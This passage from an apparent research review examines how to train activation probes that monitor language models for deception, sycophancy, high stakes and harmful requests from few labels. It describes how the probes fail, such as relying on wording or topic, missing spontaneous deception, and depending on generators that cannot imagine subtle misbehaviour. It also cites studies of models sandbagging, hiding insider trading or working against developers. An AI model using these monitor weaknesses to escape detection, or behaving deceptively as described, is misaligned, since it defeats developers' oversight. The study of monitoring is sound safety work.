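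A simple calculation shows why a moderate amount can be best. Suppose a developer has *n* real positives and adds independent generated ones until there are *un* in total. The generator's style shifts every generated activation by the same vector *c*, and *V* is the variance of the positive activations, summed over all entries. The expected squared error in the average positive activation is then

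error = V/(un) + (1 − 1/u)²‖c‖²

The first term shrinks with more examples, but the second grows with the share of generated text. If ‖c‖² equals V/n, the style shift is as large as the typical error from the real examples alone. Doubling the set with generated text then reduces the squared error by 25 percent, while tripling it gives a 22 percent reduction and making it 20 times larger gives only 5 percent.

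The calculation also predicts that heavy upsampling will help most when real examples are fewest, but Tyagi and Heimersheim found the opposite. This is probably because the generated emails weren't independent. A generator that has seen only one email tends to write variations that repeat that email's peculiarities.

The effect also depended on the probe. Linear probes improved moderately, but less at the highest ratios. Cosine-similarity probes, which compare a text's activation with the average of each class, became much worse, perhaps because repetitive emails shifted the positive average. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features kept improving even at 10 and 20 times the original number of examples. On text messages, a different source from the training emails, three to five times the original number tended to help.

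All these results are for spam, which was presumably common in GPT-4o mini's training data. Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't upsample their dishonesty examples, which would have required one model to imitate another model's lies.

### Generating examples from a definition

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes for high-stakes conversations entirely on generated text. When they simply asked GPT-4o for high- and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on particular words to convey the stakes. They therefore split the work into stages:

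1. GPT-4o writes a pair of situations of similar length, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. The request specifies a subject, the people involved and a factor such as permanent harm. In one pair, students either discover a chemical plant dumping waste into the sea or lose interest in a school compost project.
2. For each situation, GPT-4o writes a message that somebody might send. The request sets the tone, length, language and format, and asks for the two messages to be as similar as their situations allow.
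3. GPT-4o rates each message's stakes, and its own confidence, from 1 to 10. The researchers discard messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8.
4. The researchers train a bag-of-words classifier to find the most telling words, such as "minor" and "trivial", and remove messages that contain them.

This produced about 8,000 messages in four languages. A probe trained on one language, tone, length or format worked about as well on the others. The word filter worked less well, since a bag-of-words classifier was 88.9 percent accurate on the training data. The probe also rated a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

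Even so, the probe worked well on text from other sources. Its average AUROC was 0.916 on six datasets. Five contain natural text, including medical reports and social media posts about mental health, and the sixth contains synthetic records of AI systems using tools. A classifier trained on the same generated messages but using only word statistics did much worse, so the probe had learned more than a list of words.

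The test is easier than real monitoring in one respect, because McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets. GPT-4o supplied the test labels too, so the probe may partly have learned how GPT-4o labels high stakes. Those labels seem close to human judgment, since human reviewers agreed with them 87 percent of the time, while two reviewers agreed with each other 78 percent of the time.

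McKenzie and colleagues then took the probe trained on generated messages and trained it for another 20 passes on a few real examples from the sources of the test sets. As few as 32 examples clearly improved the average AUROC. With more, the probe outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which had been the strongest of the monitors they compared. Even with 256 real examples, probes trained on those alone did worse than probes trained on generated messages as well. Training on generated text first and real text afterwards worked slightly better than mixing the two.

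These results suggest that a developer with some real examples should combine them with generated text. However, half of the 32 examples were positive, so the experiment doesn't show how much three or five positives would add.

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used published books to make generated text more varied. They took passages of one to three sentences from Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books. One instance of GPT-4o rewrote each passage to include a concept such as ambition, and another rewrote it without the concept. Both kept the sentence structure. A GPT-4o classifier then relabelled every example, and the researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels. They had refined the classifier's prompt until the classifier agreed with more than 90 percent of at least 360 human labels.

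The shared structure prevents a probe from succeeding just because positive texts are longer or contain more dialogue. It also doesn't depend on the generator to produce varied sentences. But Abdelwahab and colleagues tested their probes only on other generated text, including short stories, so it is unclear how well the probes would detect the same concepts in human writing.

### How much the prompt and generator matter

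Checkervarty compared several ways of generating examples for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and instruction following. A general prompt contained a definition of the concept and one handwritten pair of contrasting examples. A detailed prompt also described the kinds of conversation in the test sets and had the generator write one kind at a time. The table shows the range of average AUROC for four generators, which each supplied 590 training examples.

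| Concept | General prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.84–0.90 | 0.93–0.95 |
| Harmful reply | 0.87–0.89 | 0.86–0.91 |
| Instruction following | 0.67–0.79 | 0.71–0.93 |

Probes trained on real examples from the same sources as the test sets reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three concepts. The detailed prompt made the largest difference for instruction following, whose kinds cover one another least. But describing the kinds doesn't always help when the set is tiny. With ten examples, probes for harmful replies reached 0.70 to 0.77 with the general prompt but only 0.60 to 0.67 with the detailed one.

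Generating more text from a vague prompt can make a probe worse. With the general prompt and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the generator, the AUROC for instruction following fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590.

A few real examples can also improve the prompt. Checkervarty had a language model read real conversations of one kind and write five generation prompts based on them. This raised the learning curve's plateau by up to 0.23 but barely changed the half-gain size. A developer could therefore use scarce positives both to train the probe and to improve the generator's prompts. The gain would probably be smaller for cases unlike the real examples.

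No generator was best for every concept. With the detailed prompt, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct produced the best probes for high-stakes situations and the worst for harmful replies. The much larger Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion parameters) produced the worst probes for instruction following, at 0.71, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 0.93. Combining text from several generators helped with high-stakes situations, made no difference for harmful replies, and made the instruction-following probes worse. Filtering the examples by wording or format had no effect.

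Checkervarty also tried red-teaming, in which one language model looks for conversations that the current probe gets wrong and another checks them. For probes first trained on 50 examples, ten rounds raised AUROC by 0.12 for instruction following, 0.05 for high-stakes situations and less than 0.01 for harmful replies. None of these probes did better than the best one trained on ordinary generated text.

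These choices changed how good a probe eventually became, but not how the concepts ranked by the amount of data they needed. Adding more generated text of the right kind didn't close the gap with real data. Probes trained this way levelled off at an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.96, compared with 0.99 to 1.00 for probes trained on real examples of the same kind.

A developer with only a few positive examples would struggle to repeat these comparisons, because choosing between prompts or generators requires a labelled test set.

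### Instructing the monitored model to misbehave

Sometimes the concept is a behaviour of the monitored model, such as lying to its users. In that case a developer can get examples from the model itself. Researchers use this approach to find persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for character traits. *Persona Matters* (2026) follows a recipe by Chen and colleagues:

1. Write five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait, and the other encourages its opposite.
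2. Ask the model 20 questions that are likely to bring out the trait, under both kinds of prompt.
3. Have another language model score the answers, and keep only those that score at least 50 out of 100 both for showing the intended trait and for coherence.
4. Average the activations for each group of answers and subtract one average from the other.

The result is a difference-of-means direction, so it can serve as a linear probe without any naturally occurring positives. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied a version of this method to 240 traits, including "dramatic" and "acerbic". *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used 240 questions on subjects from ethics to everyday advice, so that no single subject would dominate the activations. These works used the vectors to steer models, compare traits and shape training, so they provide little evidence about how well such vectors would work as monitors.

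Scoring the answers matters because a model doesn't always follow the system prompt. *Anatomy of Post-Training* also discarded refusals. This keeps the labels clean, but it leaves few or no positive examples of behaviours that the model nearly always refuses to show, including many that safety monitors look for.

In their 2025 work on deception, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoided the problem of refusals by writing the model's replies themselves. As Natarajan and colleagues describe the method, the researcher instructs the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one case and a deceptive person in the other, then inserts the same factual statement as the model's reply in both. The researcher then trains a logistic probe to identify which instruction came before the statement.

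The probe skips the last five tokens of the reply, so it uses "The blue whale is the" but not the words that make the statement true or false. It has to rely on how the instruction changed the model's activations. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used 306 pairs of this kind to train a deception probe. One of its dishonest examples is the true statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so the positive label means that the model was following an instruction to be dishonest, whether or not the statement was a lie.

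Probes trained on such simple pairs can work surprisingly well. Natarajan and colleagues report that probes trained by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on evaluations.

The method was much less reliable when Natarajan and colleagues tried the same instructions on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller open model. The average AUROC over ten datasets was 0.69. AUROC was 0.98 on straightforward lies that a prompt had asked for, but 0.52 on deliberate underperformance and 0.37 on one set of questions from MASK. Replacing the general instruction with one about lying under pressure raised the AUROC on those MASK questions to 0.70.

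Probes trained on labelled examples from the test datasets reached at least 0.99 on nine of the ten. The model's activations therefore contained enough information to detect these lies, but training on the instructed pairs hadn't produced the right direction.

In one of the errors, a prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even if that meant leaving information out. The model answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

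### Does behaviour on request look the same inside the model?

On-policy text is what the monitored model generates without being instructed to behave a certain way. Off-policy text, such as the factual statements in the deception pairs, comes from a script or another source. The answers used to find persona vectors are in between, because the model generated the words but was instructed to show the behaviour.

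One reason to expect different activations is that the instruction is still in the text the model has processed, so a probe can detect the instruction instead of the behaviour. For example, Kumar's deception probes flagged correct answers that followed an instruction to lie.

The other reason is that models process their own text differently from text by others. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every model was more certain about the next token when reading its own answers. This effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and strongest in those with about 70 billion. A 70-billion-parameter base model didn't show it, so it seems to come from post-training.

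G. and Lindsey then looked for activations that track how surprising the latest token is and how uncertain the model is about the next one. In a post-trained model, the directions of these activations on the model's own replies were nearly perpendicular to those on replies from a small Qwen model, even though the chat format was the same.

This could easily mislead a probe. If the positives are scripted and the negatives are the model's own replies, a probe can separate them by source without learning the concept. Using scripted text for both classes removes that shortcut, but the probe may still fail on the model's own text. It is unclear how serious this is for deception, because G. and Lindsey studied surprise and uncertainty, and the directions for other concepts may change less.

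Models may also react openly to text that someone else wrote and presented as theirs. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) defines prefill awareness as a model's ability to distinguish such text from its own. This ability is hard to measure for harmful behaviour, because a model that refuses to continue a harmful reply may be reacting to the harm rather than the tampering.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) makes the most direct comparison for deception. In every conversation, the system prompt for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct contained a fact, and a user asked about it. For instructed deception, the system prompt also told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. For spontaneous deception, it only described a situation that gave the model an incentive to deceive. GPT-4.1 mini judged which of the spontaneous answers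 were deceptive.

Luikham trained logistic probes on each kind of deception and tested them on both. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on honest answers and accuracy on deceptive ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.00 | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 1.00 | 98% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.98 | 93% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.92 | 89% |

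Instructed examples were therefore useful but not equivalent to spontaneous ones. In the last row, the probe was trained on the end of the prompt and scored the tokens of the answer, which was the best of several combinations of token positions. A developer without labelled spontaneous examples could not know that this combination was best.

The difference was larger when the probe had to distinguish between fabrication, omission and honesty. A probe trained on instructed answers correctly labelled 99.5 percent of spontaneous honest answers, but only 39 percent of spontaneous omissions and 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications. A probe trained on spontaneous answers correctly labelled at least 92 percent of each instructed type.

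The directions from the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.01 by chance, so they are related but far from identical. At the last token of the prompt, before the answer began, the similarities were only 0.05 and 0.01. This makes sense if an instruction determines in advance whether the model will deceive, while spontaneous deception shows little sign until the answer starts. Consistent with this, probes for spontaneous deception were only 53 percent accurate at the last prompt token.

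Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces than instructed deception, so a probe that can detect the spontaneous kind also detects the instructed kind. Or the judge's noisier labels may have made the probe rely less on details of one setting. The study covers one model and scenarios written by GPT-5 mini, so it doesn't establish how large the difference is with other models or scenarios.

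The difference probably also depends on the behaviour. According to Checkervarty, a 2026 study of off-policy training data by Kirch and colleagues found that how the examples were generated mattered most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a reply and less for those visible in its wording. Scripted text should therefore be safer for detecting requests for malware than for detecting deception.

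### When the generator can't imagine the rare case

The experiments above mostly concern concepts that are common in language models' training data, such as spam, medical emergencies and ordinary lies. The case that worries developers most may be missing from that data. A language model asked for examples of an AI agent secretly working against its developers may write the version familiar from fiction, in which the agent explains its plan, while a real agent might only leave out one line of a report.

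Tyagi and Heimersheim raise a harder version of this problem. If a highly capable misaligned model were the only system able to produce examples of its own misalignment, its developers couldn't easily check whether those examples were accurate or varied. If the model were barely capable of the behaviour, it might write the same few examples repeatedly, as GPT-4o mini sometimes did even with spam.

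Instructing the monitored model doesn't fully solve this, because the instruction has to describe the behaviour. Waiting for spontaneous examples can also fail. Luikham had planned to study a third type of deception, distortion, but had trouble getting the model to produce it spontaneously.

Filtering can make the generated set even narrower. A judge that removes ambiguous examples also removes subtle ones. If the judge is the same model as the generator, as in McKenzie et al., it is likely to share the generator's blind spots. Human reviewers can correct some of the judge's labels, but correcting labels doesn't add cases that the generator never wrote.

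A developer with a few real positives can check for this by training a probe only on generated text and then scoring the real examples with it. If the probe misses any, the generator has probably left out something important, and the missed examples can go into the next generation prompt. Even if the probe catches them all, the generated text could still lack forms of the behaviour that the known cases don't include.

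## How does a probe come to detect wording or topic instead of the concept?

A probe comes to detect wording or topic when either one separates the positive training examples from the negative ones as reliably as the concept does. Training doesn't favour the concept over these other cues, and the probe gives the most weight to whichever changes the activations most. It can then score almost perfectly on new texts from the same source but fail on texts that contain only the cue or only the concept.

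### A deception probe that detects passwords

Suppose a developer has five deceptive texts that all mention passwords and five honest texts that don't. "Deceptive" and "about passwords" fit the labels equally well. If deception shifts an activation by 1 unit along one direction and a mention of passwords shifts it by 3 units along another, the difference of means gives these directions weights of 1 and 3.

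The table shows how this probe scores four kinds of new text. The last column gives the scores when half of the training examples in each class mention passwords. The password difference between the classes then cancels, so the weights are 1 for the concept and 0 for passwords.

| New text | Score, original examples | Score, balanced examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, mentions passwords | 10 | 1 |
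| Honest, mentions passwords | 9 | 0 |
| Deceptive, another subject | 1 | 1 |
| Honest, another subject | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 5, halfway between the class averages, the original probe flags honest advice about resetting a password and misses deception about anything else. Test texts from the same source as the training texts don't reveal these errors, because they belong only to the top and bottom rows, which the probe classifies correctly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* therefore bases its conclusions on test data from other sources.

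Topics and single words can easily affect activations more than the concept does. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted a model's activations for true and false statements. When they used the activation at the last word, statements ending in "China" sometimes formed their own cluster, whether or not they were true.

More examples of the same sort make the averages more precise but leave the weights at 1 and 3. The ratio changes only if some positives don't mention passwords or some negatives do. If a share *p* of the positives and a share *q* of the negatives mention passwords, the password weight is 3(p − q). An honest text about passwords then scores 9(p − q), while a deceptive text on another subject scores 1, so the probe ranks the deceptive text higher only if p − q is below 1/9. If a developer can find only positives that mention passwords, more than eight-ninths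 of the negatives would need to mention them too.

Logistic regression with a light penalty can work with fewer of these hard negatives. If only these two directions mattered, one honest text about passwords would be enough. In a real model, the probe needs more, because with thousands of weights it can fit one exception using that text's peculiarities.

A probe can score well on the sycophancy data in *Probing and Steering* by detecting agreement instead of sycophancy, even though the data partly correct for this cue. In the positive examples, the assistant agrees with a user's false claim. In 29 percent of the negatives, the assistant agrees with a true claim, so agreement alone does not determine the label. A probe that detected only agreement would still have an AUROC of 0.855, because it would rank the positives above the other 71 percent of negatives and tie them with the rest.

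### Topic vocabulary

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied monitors for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The all-layer probe from *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged a harmless request from a user who was writing a science-fiction novel and asked whether "Neo-Ebola" sounded too derivative as a disease name.

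He and colleagues trace such errors partly to how the probe combines token scores. When it is trained on the maximum token score, or on an average weighted toward high scores, a few alarming terms can determine the result for a whole conversation. Earlier training data contained many harmless biology texts, but the false alarms persisted.

Their results also show how much a probe's score depends on the negatives in the test set. They used a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1 to 10 percent, on a logarithmic scale. Random scores would give about 0.02. A probe of the type Kramár and colleagues designed scored 0.93 when the negatives were ordinary chats, but 0.20 when the positives and negatives were all conversations about biology. The positives also differed between the two sets, so topic may not explain the whole drop.

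To make isolated terms matter less, He and colleagues averaged the scores of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows and penalised uneven scores in harmless conversations. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the average over the two biology test sets from 0.65 for the all-layer probe to 0.82.

They then had a language model write 448 harmless prompts around 64 alarming terms, in settings such as crossword clues and typo corrections. Every probe, including the new one, did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary test sets. A language model fine-tuned as a classifier also did worse, so the problem isn't limited to probes. Most of the probes also flagged people asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a game about spreading a disease. Long conversations between experts remain difficult because technical terms occur throughout them, which keeps the score high even when it is averaged over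 several windows.

Putting alarming words in both classes doesn't fully solve the problem either. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs questions such as how to kill a Python process with ones such as how to kill a person. Tsatsos then tested the probes on OR-Bench, a separate collection of prompts. At their default threshold, they flagged 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts and at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions from another dataset. But they also flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. Automated moderation supplied the OR-Bench labels, so some of these false alarms may be debatable.

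### Length, format and the generator's style

Length and position alone can reveal the label, as they did in the prompt-injection data that Kale and Vishwanath examined. A developer can check for the length cue by using each text's length as its score. Tsatsos did this on XSTest and got an AUROC of 0.508, which is near chance, so length can't explain how well his probes did there.

Formatting that is identical in both classes can dilute the signal, even though it can't reveal the label. In the high-stakes training data for *Probing and Steering*, chat-format markers made up 53 percent of the tokens in a typical example. The researchers excluded these markers before averaging the activations.

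A language model that writes the examples can add its own style to them. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) analyses what language models say in Chinese games of Werewolf, in which some players have to hide their role. Classifiers based only on word statistics were 95.9 percent accurate on the utterances they were trained on, which came from one model, but 52.7 percent accurate on utterances from other models. Memorisation probably accounts for part of the gap. These classifiers don't use activations, but a probe trained on one model's text has access to the same stylistic cue.

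### The wording of an instruction

The instructed pairs that *Probing and Steering* uses for deception differ only in the system prompt, which calls the assistant either honest or deceptive. A probe that read the system prompt could detect the word "deceptive", so the researchers let the probe read only the reply, which is 7 of the 56 tokens in one example. The probe may still detect the instruction through its effect on the reply, as Kumar's probes seem to have done.

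A probe can also learn to detect the phrasing of a request instead of its harmfulness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary instructions and questions. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. But when they were trained on either of two other datasets of harmful prompts and tested on HarmBench, they caught only between 0 and 31 percent of the harmful prompts.

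Wang and colleagues tested probes for harmful prompts by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8 to 37 percent of the resulting prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also rephrased the sentences, this rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The researchers concluded that the probes rely on phrasing. They also found that the probes rely on alarming words, wrongly flagging 40 to 80 percent of the harmless prompts in XSTest as harmful.

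The rephrasing test is less conclusive than the replacement test because every rephrased prompt was harmless, so a probe that classified all unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would also do well on it. The poor detection on HarmBench suggests that these probes often did that. Some of the misses on HarmBench may instead come from the threshold. In Tsatsos's experiments, at a threshold where the probes detected 90 percent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, they detected only 19 to 34 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, even though they ranked toxic prompts above alarming but harmless ones more than half the time.

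Wang and colleagues call this kind of superficial learning inherent to probing. A simpler explanation is that the harmful and ordinary datasets in their study differed in phrasing, and nothing in the training penalised a probe for using that difference. The models themselves were right at least 96.5 percent of the time when the researchers asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

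A well-known case of a probe learning the wrong feature concerns truth. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. They tested each network on a subject missing from its training data, such as animals or inventions, and it did well enough to suggest that it had found a general representation of truth.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B and tested them on statements negated with "not". Probes that had seen no scientific facts in training classified them with 81 to 83 percent accuracy. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent. The researchers then added the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the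 negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

A probe that had learned nothing would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 37 percent suggests that it used a cue whose meaning had reversed. That cue may have been association, or how strongly a statement's terms belong together. The terms in "The earth orbits the sun" belong together and the statement is true, but a true negated statement usually joins terms that don't. Suppose truth shifts an activation by 1 unit and association shifts it by 3, as deception and passwords did above. A difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements again has weights of 1 and 3. A true negated statement is 1 unit higher than a false one along the truth direction but 3 units lower along the association direction, so the probe scores it 1 − 9 = −8 relative to the false one.

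Marks and Tegmark responded to such failures with better-controlled data. They wrote simple statements from fixed templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and made a negated version of each. They then measured how strongly truth correlated with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text:

| Statements | Plain | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 0.85 | −0.63 |
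| Spanish translations | 0.95 | −0.89 |

A probe trained only on plain statements could succeed by detecting probable text instead of truth. Training on plain and negated statements together largely prevents this, because the correlation between truth and text probability has opposite signs in the two sets. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely endings of text that states no facts, to test whether such a probe could separate true statements from false ones.

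"The Geometry of Truth" concludes that sufficiently large models represent the truth of simple statements along a linear direction. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from statements of the form "x is smaller than y", but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated in the same direction. In the 13B model, plain and negated statements about cities separated in opposite directions in early layers and in similar directions in later ones. A probe's failure on negated statements can therefore come from the model or the layer as well as from the training data. The evidence covers only clear statements that the models were very likely to understand.

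Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false.

### Deception probes on new data

More recent deception probes, including Kumar's, often fail in the same way when the data change. In Kumar's tests, a single direction lost 20 to 40 percent of the signal, while probes that combined five or more directions reached an AUROC above 0.90. Kumar attributes this improvement to many weak features and found no compact set of directions for deception. Some of these weak features could be surface cues specific to individual datasets.

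Kumar ruled out one other explanation, that the probes were only detecting the model's uncertainty about its next token. The correlation with uncertainty never exceeded 0.454, and all 12 tests rejected uncertainty as the main signal.

Restricting the directions a probe can use may make it less likely to learn such cues. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) recorded activations while a model played harmless and harmful characters, and kept only the main directions in which these activations differed. Deception and sycophancy probes that used only these directions generalised better between datasets than probes on the full activations. A cue that also differs between the characters, such as a hostile tone, could still mislead the restricted probes.

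### Comparing the probe with word counts

A bag-of-words classifier trained on the same examples as the probe shows how well words alone predict the labels. Words alone often predict them very well. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), these classifiers had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks. They were less accurate for sentiment, where phrases like "not bad" mean something different from their separate words.

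If a word classifier does as well as the probe, the data can't show that the probe detects anything more than words. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a case close to this. A classifier using word statistics detected sycophantic replies from a Gemma model with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.03 below the activation probe. For a Llama model the gap was 0.03 to 0.08, which the researchers take as evidence that the model's activations contain some information beyond the text.

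A probe that outperforms a word classifier may still have learned nothing about deception. A word classifier treats "password", "passcode" and "login" as unrelated, while a language model gives them similar activations. The probe could therefore outperform the word classifier by detecting the topic of passwords, even in texts that never use the word.

Comparing a probe with a word classifier is least informative when labels are scarce, because the word classifier can't learn from words missing from its training examples. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word classifier's AUROC for toxicity was 0.84 with 500 labels and 0.90 with about 5,000. With five positives, it would probably do badly even if vocabulary separated the classes perfectly. If a larger dataset exists for the same concept, training the word classifier on it gives a better estimate of how well words alone separate the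 classes.

Tsatsos made the comparison harder by leaving each harmless type of XSTest prompt out of training together with the harmful type that shares its alarming words. The best text classifier, which used short sequences of characters, had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for the probes. On OR-Bench, the text classifier fell to 0.64 and the probes to between 0.67 and 0.84, so the probe's advantage nearly disappeared for one of the four models.

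### Training on random labels

A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, test for this. Abdelwahab and colleagues use a version that shuffles the training labels, or replaces the texts with random tokens, and retrains the probe. If the new probe does much worse on the unchanged test set, the original one depended on a real relation between activations and labels. Abdelwahab and colleagues also compressed the activations before training. Their probes remained accurate with fewer than 80 weights, which gives them little capacity to memorise thousands of examples.

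The password probe would pass all of these checks, because mentions of passwords predict its labels and a single direction is enough to detect them. Control tasks can therefore rule out memorisation but not reliance on a surface cue.

A more useful control here keeps the suspected cue and removes the concept. *Tells of a Lying Machine* describes classifiers trained to distinguish ordinary villagers from special roles on the same, good side. This contrast involves no deception, but the classifiers separated the two groups at least as well as they had separated deceptive from honest players. The paper concludes that the words revealed a player's role, and it doesn't present the classifiers as deception detectors.

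### Using minimal pairs

A probe that ranks the two texts of a minimal pair correctly must be using the words that differ or their effect on how the model processes the rest of the text. This test would expose the password probe, which would give almost the same score to a deceptive and an honest message about the same password.

But the words that differ can themselves be a cue. Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities can form minimal pairs, since "Chicago is in Canada" becomes true when "Toronto" replaces "Chicago". A probe that detects only whether the city and country are associated would rank nearly all such pairs correctly. It would get the negated statements wrong, because negation reverses the relation between association and truth. A developer therefore needs pairs in which the suspected cue favors the wrong answer.

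The difference between an honest and a deceptive answer may lie outside the text that the probe reads. One test set in *Probing and Steering* contains 27 scenarios in which the question and answer are identical, and only the background in the system prompt makes the answer honest or deceptive. The probe can't use the answer's wording to tell the two apart, but it can still use any consistent difference between the backgrounds.

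### Leaving out a topic or a source

A developer can leave one topic out of training and test the probe on it. If the topics differ in vocabulary, this catches a probe that has learned the vocabulary of particular topics, but not one that relies on a cue all the topics share. Azaria and Mitchell's probes passed this test because plain true statements about animals, companies and inventions all tend to pair associated terms.

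*Rift* (2026) reports an even cleaner result with the same weakness. It used honest and false answers about 12 facts each from geography, science and history. Probes trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. However, the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. As a stricter test, it suggests training on one format of deception and testing on another.

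*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a way to test separately whether a probe generalises to new statements and to new types of lie. Each statement appears in 6 to 12 conversations, all of which go into either the training set or the test set, so a probe can't succeed by remembering which statements the model lied about. The researchers then score the same probes on other types of lie. A probe that does well on new statements but poorly on other types of lie has probably learned something specific to the type it was trained on.

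Testing a probe on data from a different source changes many cues at once, including the template, the generator's style and the typical length. This makes the test harder to pass and its result harder to interpret. Tsatsos's probes did worse on OR-Bench, where the prompts had different writers and the labels followed different rules, so the drop doesn't show which cue was responsible. A good result can also mislead if both sources share a cue, such as the style of the same generator.

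## Which kinds of probe learn most from few labels?

A probe learns most from few labels when the language model has already concentrated the relevant information in one activation. A developer can encourage this by adding a question about the concept after the text, then training the probe on the activation just before the model's answer. Probes that must also learn which tokens or layers to use generally need more labels to work well. Sparse autoencoder features give the probe candidate directions to choose from, but in the largest comparison they didn't improve results on average.

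### Choosing which tokens to read

McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of pooling token scores in probes that detect high-stakes conversations. With the full training set, the best were attention pooling, mean pooling and softmax pooling (an average that gives high-scoring tokens more weight). Mean pooling was best on smaller training sets, and the other two overtook it only once they had enough data.

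Attention probes may need more data because they learn a second set of weights that sets how much each token counts. Softmax pooling has no such weights. A likely reason for its weaker results with few examples is that the probe's token scores are still inaccurate, and softmax pooling also uses those scores to weight the tokens. Mean pooling weights every token equally, so more of the errors cancel.

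The last-token probe did poorly in this study, but it learned fastest in Wu and Wei's experiments on true and false statements. The table gives the number of weights and the half-gain size (in labels) for this probe and for their all-layer probe on three Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Weights, last-token | Half-gain size, last-token | Weights, all-layer | Half-gain size, all-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
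| 0.5B | 896 | 1,788 | 21,504 | 8,177 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 99 | 100,352 | 2,132 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 15 | 655,360 | 243 |

The last-token probe is smaller than the all-layer probe and needs fewer labels on each model. But the number of weights doesn't determine how many labels a probe needs, since both probes have more weights on larger models and yet need fewer labels. The last-token probe's advantage varies between model families. Wu and Wei's fitted constants imply that the all-layer probe needs about 11 times as many labels as the last-token probe in Qwen2.5, but only 1.1 times as many in Gemma-4.

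The all-layer probe first overtakes the last-token probe at 10,000 labels on the three largest Qwen2.5 models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. Even with a million labels, its lead in AUROC is below 0.005 on the two largest models.

Wu and Wei also tested learned weights over the last 64 tokens, using one layer. With 100 labels, a probe on the last token alone had an AUROC 0.03 to 0.07 higher than one with learned weights, depending on the model. The learned weights first did better at 316 labels on the 32B model, 1,000 on the 7B model and about 3,200 on the 1.5B model.

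The two studies probably disagree about the last token because their texts differ. Wu and Wei's statements are one sentence long, and their probe reads a formatting token just before the model's reply. In the other study, the stakes of a conversation can depend on details anywhere in it, and the model will not necessarily summarise them at the end. Mean pooling is therefore a sensible default, at least for a concept spread throughout a text.

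Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network is unlikely to help. On Wu and Wei's statements, a network with 256 hidden units lowered AUROC by an average of 0.001, even with a million labels.

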